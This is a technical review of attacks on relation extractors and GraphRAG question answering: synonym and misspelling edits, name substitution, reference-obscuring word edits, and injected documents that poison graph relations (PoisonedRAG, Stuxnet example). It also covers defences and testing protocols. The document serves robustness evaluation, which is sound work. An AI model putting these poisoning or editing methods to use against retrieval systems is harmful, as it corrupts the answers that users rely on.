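In studies from 2020 to 2024, altered sentences lowered the score of almost every relation extractor tested. The losses ranged from less than 3 points to nearly 88. Much of that range comes from how freely the tests could change a sentence, especially its two names, and from whether the altered sentences still expressed the original relation.

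### Six extractors under character and word edits

Haq and colleagues attacked three SemEval extractors with 500 sentences and three TACRED extractors with 1,000. The table shows the results of their combined TF-IDF and deletion attack. In each pair of percentages, the first is for character edits and the second is for word edits. The fourth column gives the success rate implied by the loss of accuracy, and the fifth gives the published success rate.

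| Model (dataset) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Implied success | Published success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (SemEval) | 81.2 | 14.6 / 15.2 | 82 / 81 | 91.5 / 94.3 |
| LSTM (SemEval) | 83.4 | 17.1 / 17.4 | 79 / 79 | 93.6 / 91.2 |
| R-BERT (SemEval) | 87.7 | 22.5 / 20.6 | 74 / 77 | 92.7 / 90.8 |
| PA-LSTM (TACRED) | 62.6 | 12.9 / 14.1 | 79 / 77 | 97.4 / 95.3 |
| PA-LSTM with a graph network (TACRED) | 64.5 | 13.1 / 18.7 | 80 / 71 | 96.2 / 92.4 |
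| SpanBERT (TACRED) | 69.1 | 18.4 / 23.1 | 73 / 67 | 95.5 / 92.1 |

According to the abstract, the attack lowered the average score from 80% to below 20%. The averages in the table are 74.8% before the attack and 16.4% or 18.2% after it. R-BERT stayed above 20% under both kinds of edit, and SpanBERT did so under word edits. On each dataset the BERT-type model kept 3 to 5 points more than the next best.

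The published success rate and remaining accuracy are inconsistent for all six models, including R-BERT. The mismatch would remain even if accuracy before the attack had been 100%, as it should be for sentences that every model had labelled correctly. The implied success rates of 67% to 82% are safer to quote, and even at those rates the attack is very damaging.

Some of that damage may have occurred because the edits obscured the relation. Haq and colleagues also report an accuracy for human readers, though they don't explain how they measured it. For the sentences that fooled R-BERT, human accuracy fell from 98.1% on the originals to 75.3% on the altered versions. For those that fooled the other five models, it fell by between 1 and 10 points. If the readers were judging the relation, about a quarter of the edits that fooled R-BERT had obscured it, and R-BERT is more robust than its score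 under attack suggests.

Haq and colleagues compared their word-level attack with TextFooler, PWWS and particle swarm search, keeping the entity mentions unchanged in all four. Every attack left every model with accuracy between 13% and 27%. Their own attack appears to be the best or close to the best against the two TACRED models that contain more than an LSTM, but the comparison uses the character-edit results for these models (13.1% and 18.4%). With the word-edit results (18.7% and 23.1%), it would be the weakest of the four attacks on both models.

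The kinds of edit that worked also limit what we can conclude about rewording. Synonyms were the most effective word edit on TACRED, but on SemEval the most effective one against R-BERT was repeating an unimportant word, which few writers would do. Haq and colleagues suggest that models trained on SemEval had learned to handle synonyms because its training sentences already contain some, such as "caused" and "resulted". They don't report accuracy when synonyms are the only edit.

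### Sentences that fool more than one model

Sentences altered to fool one extractor often fool another, especially when the first extractor is the stronger one. In the same study, sentences developed against SpanBERT fooled PA-LSTM 81.4% of the time, while sentences developed against PA-LSTM fooled SpanBERT 52.3% of the time. The difference was larger on SemEval, where the transfer rate was 78.1% from R-BERT to the convolutional network and 32.9% in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues found lower rates but the same pattern on Wiki80, with 57.6% from BERT to a convolutional network and 14.8% in the other direction.

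A likely reason is that a stronger model forces the attack to make bigger changes. Some of those changes will have removed the relation, so any competent extractor should change its label, and part of the transfer is therefore correct behavior. A local BERT-type model is still a good place to develop test sentences when a tester can send only a few queries to a rented extractor. If the rented extractor labels them correctly, it may still have different weaknesses.

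### One attack in three studies

PWWS, which replaces words with WordNet synonyms, gave very different results on TACRED in three studies. It cost SpanBERT 67% of its accuracy in the tests by Haq and colleagues. Li, Chen and colleagues used it on BERT, whose F1 fell from 67.5 to 37.7, a loss of 44%. Jiang and colleagues ran it against two BERT-type models and a convolutional network, and it changed an average of only 19.8% of their correct labels. (They define their success rate as a share of all sentences, but their counts match a share of the correctly labelled ones.)

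How the studies treat "no relation" probably explains much of the gap between the last two. Jiang and colleagues count it as an ordinary label, and 79% of TACRED's test sentences have it. Swapping synonyms will rarely make a model predict a relation where there is none, so these sentences lower the attack's success rate, while F1 mostly reflects the 21% of sentences that do state a relation. On Wiki80, which has no such label, the two studies' results are almost the same. PWWS changed 38% of correct labels in one and lowered BERT's F1 by 39% in the other. The result from Haq and colleagues is still unusually high, even though their version of PWWS changed fewer words.

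Wiki80 is therefore the better dataset for judging how much the rules of an attack matter. The part-of-speech method of Jiang and colleagues does not change any names and adjusts each replacement to fit the grammar. When it targeted nouns and verbs, it changed 30% of BERT's correct predictions on Wiki80. TextFooler, which has no such restrictions, changed 91% of a stronger model's correct predictions on the same dataset.

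### How much extractors rely on names

Li, Hogan and Shang used TextFooler to attack 1,000 random test sentences from each of three datasets. Their main target was FineCL, a BERT-type model given extra training on relations before training on the labelled data. TextFooler cut its accuracy from 92.7% to 18.1% on SemEval, from 90.1% to 27.6% on Re-TACRED, and from 96.1% to 8.5% on Wiki80. Another table in the paper gives the reduced SemEval accuracy as 15.9%. The researchers describe no human check of the altered sentences, so an unknown share of the successful attacks is invalid.

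They also attacked a similar model, ERICA, and the results show that a single attack is weak evidence of which extractor is more robust. On Wiki80, ERICA did slightly better than FineCL under TextFooler, with 12.1% against 8.5%. But FineCL did much better under BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, with 37.8% against ERICA's 15.7%.

Li, Hogan and Shang tested whether extractors depend more on names or on the words around them. TextFooler changed part of a name in 77.1% of its attacks on SemEval, 52.6% on Re-TACRED and 90.7% on Wiki80. On Wiki80, names made up 17% of the words but 36% of the changed words, and the gap was larger on SemEval. They concluded that current models rely too heavily on names.

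Using all the words in a sentence as the baseline favors that conclusion, because TextFooler never changes function words such as "the" and "of". If these make up about half of a sentence, names' share of the words TextFooler can change is twice as large, or about 24% on SemEval, 18% on Re-TACRED and 35% on Wiki80. Names made up 38%, 13% and 36% of the words it did change, so only on SemEval would their share of the changes clearly exceed the baseline. Attempts on names also succeeded more often than attempts on other words, by 6 to 10 points on each dataset, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

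Li, Chen and colleagues tested the same dependence by hiding parts of the sentence from a BERT extractor. When it saw only the two names, its F1 on TACRED was 42.9, compared with 67.5 for the full sentence. With only the names hidden, its F1 was 36.6. On Wiki80, it scored 66.5 with the names alone and 52.4 with them hidden. The extractor therefore did better with the names alone than with the rest of the sentence, whereas a person would do far worse.

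However, part of the model's difficulty was that its training data had no hidden names. Hiding half the names during training raised F1 on TACRED sentences with hidden names from 36.6 to 55.8 and left F1 on ordinary sentences about the same. On a set of complete sentences that the extractor got wrong when given only the names, the same training raised F1 by only 4 points, from 57.4 to 61.5. Most of the 19-point gain therefore seems to come from familiarity with the marker that replaces the names, and a smaller part from better use of the rest of the sentence.

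### Replacing the names in twelve ways

Nolano and colleagues left the rest of the sentence alone and replaced the subject, the object or both. They used four strategies, which they illustrate with "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa":

- Same role: a name that fills the same place in another sentence with the same relation, such as Michelangelo for Leonardo.
- Same type: a name of the same kind from a sentence with a different relation, such as Barack Obama.
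- Different type: a name of another kind, such as Stratolaunch, an aerospace company.
- Masking: a marker that stands for a missing word.

Combining four strategies with three choices of what to replace gives twelve test sets, all built from TACRED. The tests covered six extractors, one of them in two versions. The table gives the average F1 of all seven models.

| Strategy | Subject replaced | Object replaced | Both replaced |
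|---|---|---|---|
| Same role | 53.8 | 50.1 | 48.1 |
| Same type | 50.5 | 45.6 | 39.2 |
| Different type | 40.1 | 22.9 | 16.0 |
| Masking | 33.5 | 20.6 | 14.5 |

The published average F1 over all twelve sets is 35.0, down from 68.0 on the standard test, a loss of 33 points or 48.5% of the original score. The average for one model, SpanBERT, seems to be a misprint. Its twelve scores average 35.0, not the published 26.1, and correcting this raises the overall average to about 36.

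The size of the drop varied widely between models. Same-role replacements lowered the score of LUKE, which learns separate representations for entities, by 3 to 7 points. The score of TYP-Marker, which writes each name's type into the sentence, fell by 3 to 9 points, and that of SuRE, which treats extraction as a kind of summarising, fell by 37 to 46. A back-end built on LUKE or TYP-Marker would be much less affected than the average drop suggests.

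The comparison also lacks a score for the same sentences before they were altered. Nolano and colleagues could alter only the 6,277 test sentences in which both names had an entry in Wikidata, a public knowledge base, but the standard scores are for all 15,509. Judging by the team's counts of "no relation" labels, about 39% of the 6,277 sentences state a relation, compared with 21% of the full test set. A larger share of real relations usually raises F1, so the models may have started from a higher score and lost more than the published figures show.

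Li, Chen and colleagues ran a gentler version of the same-type test in 2020, using random replacements from lists of common names and from a language model. BERT's F1 on TACRED fell from 67.5 to 57.8. Replacing words between the two names with similar ones instead lowered it to 60.4. They checked 200 altered sentences by hand and found only two with the wrong label, so this is the cleanest evidence that ordinary changes of name and wording cause errors. The losses of 7 to 10 points are much smaller than those from searching for the worst change.

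### The drift to "no relation"

The models in the study by Nolano and colleagues returned "no relation" much more often when names were changed. On the standard test, TYP-Marker returned this label 1.3 points too often. With both names replaced, the excess rose to 11.6 points for same-role names, 13.3 for same-type names and 28.1 for names of a different type. SuRE returned the label slightly too rarely on the standard test, but at least 26 points too often on every altered set.

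The training data encourage this because most TACRED sentences have no relation between the marked names, which makes "no relation" the best guess on unfamiliar input. In one altered sentence, NASA held preferred shares in Fidelity Investments. All the models except TYP-Marker answered "no relation", although the correct label was still parent organisation. A knowledge base built by such an extractor would mainly be missing facts about unfamiliar people and companies.

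### Whether masks and wrong-type names are fair tests

Six of the twelve test sets use masks or names of the wrong type, and these six account for most of the average loss. On the other six, which use same-role or same-type names, the average F1 is 47.9, a loss of 20 points instead of 33.

A mask can remove information that the label depends on. TACRED has separate labels for city, state and country of residence. If a sentence says that a man lives somewhere but the place name is masked, nobody can tell which label is right. Masking also affects the version of the NLI model that checks types, which accepts a relation only between suitable types of entity. Nolano and colleagues gave masked names no type, so this version could return little except "no relation". Its F1 was 0.0 on all three masked sets, which reflects the design of the test more than the model's ability to interpret the sentence.

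Replacing a name with one of the wrong type can change what the sentence means. In "Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall", the verb most naturally means covering a wall with paint, so the relation *created* no longer fits. Many TACRED labels also apply only to a person or only to an organisation, so if a company replaces a person, the correct answer may be "no relation". Nolano and colleagues checked how often a replacement produced a similar relation and found few cases, but their check doesn't cover sentences that no longer fit any label.

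The NLI model also shows that a test with wrong-type subjects can favour a version that doesn't check types. With same-role subjects, the version that checks types had an F1 of 63.4, compared with 42.6 for the version without the check. With subjects of a different type, the scores were 24.4 and 37.4 respectively. A question answering system needs to handle same-role subjects far more than wrong-type ones. Masks and wrong-type names are useful for finding out what a model relies on, but their scores shouldn't be used as evidence of how well a system will handle the sentences it processes in use.

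### Ordinary sentences that cause invented relations

Rosenman and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction without altering any sentences. They ran a SpanBERT extractor on English Wikipedia and picked out sentences where it assigned the same relation to two different pairs of names, because at least one of the two assignments is usually wrong. They sampled 100 sentences for each of 30 relations, and two of the researchers labelled all 10,844 pairs by hand.

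Models make errors such as giving the year Ed was born as the birth year of his father, John, because they check whether the sentence mentions a relation and whether the two entities are of suitable types, but not whether the relation holds between those two. Rosenman and colleagues attribute this to TACRED, where only 17.2% of sentences have labels for more than one pair of entities. The training data therefore has few sentences about a marriage in which the marked people are not the couple, so training does little to teach a model the difference.

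The researchers then added the misleading pairs to the standard TACRED test. SpanBERT's recall stayed at 70.9, but its precision fell from 70.8 to 43.3 and its F1 from 70.8 to 53.8. The other three models' F1 scores fell to between 50 and 55. The researchers chose sentences where a model already looked suspect, so these scores don't reflect everyday error rates. But unlike most attack results, they come from sentences that people wrote for ordinary readers, with labels that the researchers checked.

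This seems to conflict with Nolano and colleagues' conclusion that models don't use entity types, which they based on how often the models' predictions failed to match the types of the new names. But their measure counts "no relation" as a mismatch whenever some relation would have been possible, so a model that relies on types but defaults to "no relation" for strange names would fail it too. Rosenman and colleagues have more direct evidence that models rely on types. Of 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that named both a person and a religion, a RoBERTa extractor recorded the religion as the person's own in 38%, and 42 of the 100 cases they checked were wrong. An extractor can therefore report false relations between familiar-looking names as well as miss real ones between unfamiliar names.

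Models trained to answer questions about a passage reported fewer false relations. They answered questions such as "Who founded FB?" instead of choosing a label, and the relation counted as present if the answer was the other marked name. The SpanBERT version was right on 78.7% of the misleading pairs, compared with 42.5% for the ordinary SpanBERT extractor. It did worse on the standard TACRED test, with an F1 of 59.1 against 70.8. A builder who cares more about avoiding false facts than missing true ones might accept the lower F1.

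### Large language models as extractors

None of these attacks targeted a large language model that extracts relations by following an instruction. Such a model has not been shaped by TACRED's shortage of labelled pairs or its bias towards "no relation", so the size of the losses can't carry over, though some of the causes might. He and colleagues argue, from earlier work, that large language models rely on names even more, because their output follows what they learned about an entity in training even when the sentence contradicts it.

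More recent studies test related questions. *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a bias in the models' relation predictions on TACRED and a financial dataset, and *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) examines how well language models generalise when they extract biographical facts. Judging by their titles, neither appears to test attacks on wording. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), a study of academic articles, comes closer to a robustness test. It uses a large language model to write descriptions of the entities for a smaller extractor. Randomly replacing 20% of the descriptions lowered F1 from 0.684 to 0.652. The sentences themselves stayed the same, so the result shows tolerance of bad background information but does not measure the effect of rewording. Anyone who uses a prompted language model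 in a back-end therefore has to measure its robustness directly.

### Spell checking

The simplest fix is to correct the text before it reaches the extractor. Haq and colleagues ran Google's spelling checker on their misspelled sentences, and the attack's success rate fell to 19–26% on SemEval and 33–39% on TACRED. The checker handled inserted and deleted characters best and often missed look-alikes, such as "@" in place of "a".

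This is a large improvement for little effort, but a checker can't help against synonyms, which contain no mistakes. The attack also chose its misspellings without the checker in place. A fairer test would send every query through both the checker and the extractor, so that the search could find misspellings that get past the checker. In a medical or legal system, the checker would have to leave names alone, because it might change a rare drug name to a common one.

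### Training on altered sentences

The usual way to fix a model that fails when words are edited is to add altered sentences, with their original labels, to its training data. Three studies did this and got very different results.

| Study and model | Score on altered sentences before | Score after retraining | Altered sentences used in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haq and colleagues, R-BERT on SemEval, word edits | 20.6% | 38.8% | Apparently from a new search |
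| Li, Chen and colleagues, BERT on TACRED, PWWS | F1 of 37.7 | F1 of 72.1 | The same set as before |
| Jiang and colleagues, average of their models | 0% | 71.6% | The same set as before |

Haq and colleagues altered 2,000 SemEval and 5,000 TACRED training sentences and retrained models on them. Every model improved, but none reached 40% accuracy under attack. The attack had to change more words after retraining (17.2% instead of 14.2% for R-BERT), which suggests that they ran the search again on the retrained model. They don't report how retraining affected accuracy on ordinary sentences.

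The other two studies tested their retrained models on the altered sentences they had developed against the original model. Jiang and colleagues used only sentences that had fooled the original model, which is why the score starts at zero. They needed about 4,000 extra training examples before all their models passed 65%. Searching for new mistakes in a retrained model is a much harder test than checking whether it still makes the old ones, which probably explains most of the difference in the table.

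Li, Chen and colleagues found that, after retraining, BERT's F1 was 72.1 on the sentences altered by PWWS but only 65.9 on the unaltered ones, although an attack shouldn't make sentences easier. The model may have learned to recognise typical PWWS replacements, or the altered set may contain easier sentences than the full test set. Either way, the higher score doesn't show that BERT became better at reading reworded text.

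The undersensitivity test hides the most informative word in each sentence. BERT switched to "no relation" for only 32.6% of the sentences, and for 89.0% after training on similar examples. But every training example with a hidden word had the label "no relation", so the marker replacing the word was enough to predict the label.

Retraining can also reduce accuracy on ordinary text. When Li, Chen and colleagues added training sentences with randomly changed names and wording, BERT's F1 on altered TACRED sentences rose from 58.3 to 64.1, but its F1 on the originals fell from 67.5 to 63.8. A system used mostly on unaltered documents might therefore perform worse after retraining. On Wiki80, the same training produced a larger gain on altered sentences and a drop of only half a point on the originals.

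Rosenman and colleagues got better results by retraining on real sentences. They added half of their challenge set to the training data, making the training data 8% larger. On the misleading pairs in the other half, SpanBERT's accuracy doubled from 41.6% to 83.4%, and BERT's rose from 63.7% to 72.7%. Scores on the standard test barely changed or improved slightly. Both halves were selected in the same way, so some of the gain may be specific to examples selected that way. But labelling more pairs per sentence addresses a known gap in the data.

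### Perturbing the embeddings

Generating thousands of altered sentences takes many queries. Li, Hogan and Shang avoid this by altering the embeddings, the word vectors inside the model. Their method, READ, builds on a standard form of adversarial training:

min_θ E_(X,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

X is the embeddings of a sentence, y is its correct label, f_θ is the model with adjustable values θ, and L is the error, or loss. The inner part looks for the shift δ, no larger than ε, that makes the error as large as possible. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce the average error on the shifted sentences. The shifted embeddings needn't correspond to real words, and training finds δ by following the gradient for a few steps, so it needs no list of synonyms.

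READ makes two changes for relation extraction. First, it stores useful shifts for each word, with separate records for words inside names and words in the surrounding text. Second, it leaves a random 10% to 15% of the surrounding words unshifted. This gives the model some clean context to learn from and, because the total shift has a fixed limit, puts more of it on the names. In a test on SemEval, almost all the gain in robustness came from the second change.

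The table gives FineCL's accuracy under attack with normal training and with READ. TextBugger mixes misspellings with word replacements, and PGD is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients.

| Attack | SemEval | Re-TACRED | Wiki80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.2 → 51.5 | 56.4 → 76.2 | 58.7 → 76.3 |
| TextBugger | 39.2 → 42.6 | 31.7 → 34.0 | 26.3 → 28.8 |
| BAE | 30.5 → 32.5 | 41.4 → 49.6 | 37.8 → 40.0 |
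| TextFooler | 15.9 → 18.8 | 27.6 → 38.9 | 8.5 → 10.7 |

READ gained an average of about 16 points against PGD and 4 points against the other attacks. PGD searches in much the same way as the training does, so the model had already been trained on very similar attacks. Replacing a word moves its embedding much further than the small shifts used in training, and in a direction that the training may not have covered. The gain of 11 points against TextFooler on Re-TACRED is substantial, but on Wiki80 the model still failed on almost nine sentences in ten.

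READ did little to reduce the reliance on names that it was meant to correct. On Wiki80, names made up 36.4% of the words that TextFooler changed before the training and 35.4% after it. Attempts on names succeeded 80.0% of the time, down from 84.2%. However, accuracy on the unaltered test sentences rose by about half a point to a point, and when only 1% of the SemEval training data was available, F1 rose from 50.8 to 53.2.

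### Retesting with a different attack

Two older methods in the same study, FreeLB and TA-VAT, show why a retest can't rely on the kind of attack used in training. Both also train on shifted embeddings. On Re-TACRED, they raised accuracy under PGD from 56.4% to 64.2% and 68.6%, respectively, but lowered it under TextBugger from 31.7% to 29.8% and 28.9%. A team that retested only with PGD would have reported a clear improvement, even though the model had become slightly easier to fool with ordinary text.

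Each attack makes a limited range of changes. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, and TextFooler takes nearby words from one set of word vectors. A model can learn to ignore those replacements without learning the many other ways to express the relation. Tests of the retrained model therefore have to include changes from a source that the training didn't use. If the model was retrained on WordNet synonyms, for example, a tester could use paraphrases written by people, new names, and real sentences with several plausible entity pairs.

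The tester should also rerun each search on the retrained model, with the same query limit, and measure accuracy on unaltered sentences. The retest should include sentences whose relation was changed by the edit, because training on relation-preserving edits rewards a model for keeping its label when a sentence is edited.

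## Following a changed sentence through to the answer

Some wrong triples never affect an answer, while others make dozens of answers wrong, so an extractor that mislabels 20% of altered sentences does not make a question answering system give 20% more wrong answers. The system's error rate also depends on how often the documents repeat each fact, which facts users ask about, and how many facts a question combines.

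Repetition protects against missed relations. Suppose an extractor misses a relation in 30% of the sentences that state it, and three sentences state the same fact. If one correct extraction is enough and the misses are independent, the graph will lack the fact only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. The misses won't be independent, since sentences about the same fact often share an unfamiliar name, so repetition helps less than this. Repetition also makes invented relations more likely, because every extra sentence about two people is another chance to record a marriage that never took place. If the chance is 2% per sentence, the chance of at least one false triple in 50 sentences is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. GraphRAG gives repeated relations more weight, which reduces the harm from invented ones but also gives little weight to a true fact that appears only once.

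Extraction errors are more likely to affect questions that combine several facts. If 90% of the necessary triples are right, the system has both triples right for a two-fact question 81% of the time, and all three right for a three-fact question 73% of the time. A single wrong triple can also affect many questions. If the graph has the wrong parent company for a firm, the system may give wrong answers about who owns the firm, where its owner is based and who runs the group. But users may never ask about most of the triples in a large graph. The answer can also be right when the triple is wrong, because the language model may get the fact from its training or from the original passage, which some systems also provide.

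### Comparing the graphs, then the answers

These effects are hard to predict, so the tester has to measure the answers directly:

1. Build the graph several times from the unaltered text, using the same model version and settings, and ask the same questions each time. The differences show how much the system varies by itself.
2. Alter the source sentences within the limits of the claim, and have people check that each one still expresses the same relation.
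3. Build the graph the same number of times from the altered text, and compare its triples with the earlier ones.
4. Ask the same questions and compare the answers.
5. For each answer that went wrong, put the original triple back, update any summary that relies on it, and ask again. If the right answer returns, the triple was the cause.

It also helps to ask each question once without giving the system any documents. If the language model can answer from memory, that question is a poor test of the graph.

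The first step matters because language models produce different triples from the same text. Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025), in *ATOM*, ran GPT-4.1 three times on the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles about COVID-19. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. To compare two sets of facts, A and B, they used the Jaccard similarity:

J = (facts in both A and B) / (facts in A or B or both).

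The second and third runs had similarities of only 0.21 and 0.22 with the first. If each run produced ten facts, two runs would share three or four. Each fact included start and end dates, so some of the disagreement may have been about dates and not relations. The similarity rose to about 0.54, or seven shared facts in ten, when the input was a list of short statements with one fact each. Lairgi and colleagues repeated only the extraction, so that figure excludes any variation in how a model splits the text into statements. Splitting also raised recall from 41% to 72% but lowered precision from 67% to 57%, partly because the model added facts it had inferred.

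A study that compares one graph built before an attack with one built after it could therefore find that most of the facts had changed, even if the attack had no effect.

Updates to a hosted model are another source of variation. Habib and colleagues, who extract access rules from written policies, ran the same single-model setup on the same sentences with two versions of DeepSeek-Chat. Between the versions, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.5% on a set of health-record policies and from 84.0% to 58.7% on a university's policies, while it rose slightly on a third set. If a model is updated between the baseline test and the attack, a change in accuracy may come from the update rather than the attack.

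### A worked example

Suppose a company's system answers questions from its contracts and reports. A tester rewords 200 sentences that each state one fact, and takes 300 questions from the system's logs. The system answers 270 of the questions correctly with the first graph. The table shows how later graphs differ from the first, averaged over several builds. For simplicity, assume that no answer changes from wrong to right.

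| Stage | Rebuilt from unaltered text | Built from altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Triples that differ from the first graph, out of 200 | 12 | 40 |
| Those that no other sentence makes up for | 7 | 26 |
| Those that at least one question needs | 3 | 11 |
| Questions that need them, out of 300 | 8 | 31 |
| Answers that change from right to wrong | 6 | 22 |

The altered text changed 40 of the 200 triples (20%), but 12 of those would probably have changed anyway, so the rewording accounts for about 28 (14%). Other sentences made up for 14 of the 40 changes, and another 15 involved triples that weren't needed for any question. The other 11 affected 31 questions, nine of which the system still answered correctly, perhaps from the original passages.

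Accuracy was 90% with the first graph, 88% after a clean rebuild and 82.7% with the altered text. The rewording therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points from the clean rebuild, much less than one would expect from the extractor's results.

Suppose that 12 of the 22 wrong answers depend on one triple, which records the parent company of Delmar Labs. If the extractor had handled the sentence behind that triple correctly, the altered text would have caused only ten wrong answers, four more than a clean rebuild, a difference of 1.3 points. The result depends heavily on one sentence, even with a sample of 300 questions, so the tester should also report how many different triples the wrong answers come from.

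### Distracting sentences in 2017

Researchers were testing whole question answering systems this way before GraphRAG existed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, studied sixteen systems that picked out the answer to a question directly from a Wikipedia paragraph, without stored triples. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence mentioned a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and one system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

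Crowd workers corrected the grammar of these sentences and removed any that contradicted the right answer. For each question, the attack tried up to five of the remaining sentences and kept the one that produced the worst answer. On 1,000 questions, the systems' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding one approved sentence at random, without querying the system, still lowered the average to 46.6, so about three quarters of the drop did not depend on searching for the worst sentence.

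People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5 under the full attack, but only to 89.2 with a random sentence. Jia and Liang explain that when several groups of people answer versions of the same question, at least one group will often make a mistake, even if the paragraph hasn't changed. Taking the worst result counts those ordinary mistakes as successes for the attack.

Jia and Liang checked 100 of one system's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence contradicted the right answer. Such contradictions are much rarer than in most word-substitution attacks, because adding a sentence leaves the original evidence in place. Retraining one system on such sentences raised its F1 under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had mostly learned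 to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers.

### A few changed words in GraphRAG

In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker can edit a few words in the source documents but can't add new documents. They used GPT-4o-mini to build graphs in Microsoft's GraphRAG and in LightRAG, a similar system. They tested two attacks, one meant to lower accuracy on questions in general and the other to change the answers to particular questions.

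The general attack changed 60 of the 134,072 words in a text about the Russo-Ukrainian War. Answer accuracy fell from 95% to 50% in GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% in LightRAG.

This attack obscures who or what a phrase refers to. Take two invented sentences: "Ana Ruiz founded Delmar Labs. In 2004 she sold it to Norvane." To connect them, the system has to work out that "she" is Ruiz and "it" is Delmar Labs. If the second sentence is changed to say that "the executive sold the business to Norvane", the system may create two new entities, "the executive" and "the business". Ruiz and her company would then each appear twice in the graph, with nothing linking Delmar Labs to Norvane, so the system could not answer a question about who bought the company Ruiz founded.

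The standard benchmarks for relation extraction would not reveal this failure because they test one sentence at a time. An extractor that finds a sale between "the executive" and "the business" has labelled that sentence correctly. The error comes from failing to match those phrases with names elsewhere in the text.

The sample was small. GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 questions for each text, and people reviewed them. The accuracy figures are all multiples of 5%, which fits a set of 20 questions. If there were 20, GraphRAG went from 19 right answers to 10, and the margin of error around that final 50% is about 22 points. A net loss of nine answers on the same 20 questions is still unlikely to be due to chance.

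Wen and colleagues also tried synonym swaps in the style of TextFooler, after which both systems scored 85%. On 20 questions, GraphRAG lost two correct answers and LightRAG lost one, which could easily be ordinary variation. The attack that most damaged extractors in earlier studies may therefore have done little harm here, but the published table of changed words omits the synonym swaps, so it is unclear how many were made.

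There is no result for a graph rebuilt from unaltered text. The synonym test is a partial substitute because it also required a new graph. Accuracy stayed at 85% in that test, so rebuilding the graph alone is unlikely to explain the fall to 50%.

The missing baseline is a bigger problem for the comparison of the graphs. In GraphRAG, only 105 of the original 379 relationships survived the general attack, and the Jaccard similarity between the original and attacked sets was 0.16. Wen and colleagues conclude that the attack almost completely rewrote the structure of the graphs. If so, 60 changed words removed 274 relationships, more than four each. One changed word could plausibly do that, because renaming a well-connected entity changes all its relationships. But Lairgi and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.21 between runs on identical text. They used a different model and different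 documents, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, many of the 274 relationships might have disappeared even if the graph had been rebuilt from the original text, so the loss of right answers is better evidence of damage.

The edits may also have changed the meaning. The language model that made them was told to keep the local meaning while weakening the references, and Wen and colleagues report no human check of the results. If a reader can't tell who "the executive" is either, the system is right not to link the phrase to Ruiz. To check such an edit, people would have to read the surrounding passage and say whom each phrase refers to, since the altered sentence could look fine by itself.

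The targeted attack succeeded for 93.1% of the chosen questions about *The Little Prince*, and the average over three texts was 91.3%. The smallest edit to the novel changed 48 of its 94,496 words, and the average edit changed 155. The abstract and introduction use the smaller figure to show how few words the attack needed.

This attack also changed facts or tone, so it did not preserve the relations. Its high success rate shows that GraphRAG treats its documents as accurate, which is a serious weakness if outsiders can edit them. The rate isn't evidence that the extractor makes errors when rewording leaves the relations unchanged.

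### When the attacker adds text

Editing a sentence can remove the evidence for the right answer, while adding a false sentence leaves that evidence in place. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who can add documents but can't edit existing ones. They first tried an older attack, PoisonedRAG, which adds passages that state a wrong answer to a chosen question. They compared GraphRAG with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model without building a graph. They used four sets of about 300 questions each.

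| Questions | Attack success on ordinary RAG | On GraphRAG | On LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Computer security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the lower success rates. When a true and a false statement appear in the same chunk of text, the language model tends to record the true one. GraphRAG also favours well-connected entities when it looks for an answer, whereas an isolated false statement usually involves a poorly connected entity.

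The graph also makes it possible to attack relations that several questions share. In one example, the graph records that the Stuxnet malware uses the DLL injection technique. A question about detecting Stuxnet and another about stopping it both depend on that relation, so replacing it with a false one can spoil both answers. An attack of this kind succeeded for up to 98% of the targeted questions.

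These success rates also need a baseline, which is the system's error rate on the unchanged text. If any wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, the rate includes questions the system would have got wrong anyway. An attack that did nothing would show a 30% success rate against a system that normally fails on 30% of the questions.

### Rewording tests of two extractors in 2026

Two studies from 2026 measured how rewording affects extractors built on language models. Neither tested how the rewording affected a question answering system's answers, but both show how much a result can depend on the scoring.

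Habib and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 40 policy sentences from each of three collections. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, which left 36 to 38 per collection. They first tested a single model as the extractor and counted a result as correct only if it matched the expected rule exactly. They then rescored the results by meaning.

| Policies | Exact matches, original sentences | Exact matches, paraphrases | Drop in exact matches | Drop when scored by meaning |
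|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 58.3% | 8.3% | 50.0 points | 19.4 points |
| Conference management | 89.5% | 47.4% | 42.1 points | 18.4 points |
| Course registration | 58.3% | 22.2% | 36.1 points | 13.9 points |

Exact matching marked some answers wrong even though the extractor had followed its instructions. For example, its prompt said to use the sentence's own verb, so it returned "submit" when a paraphrase replaced "send" with "submit", and this was counted as an error. The second scoring method accepted synonyms but still rejected answers that named a different person or resource, or that turned a permission into a prohibition. Habib and colleagues attribute roughly half of the sharp drop in scores to the scoring method, and the share was slightly more than half on each collection.

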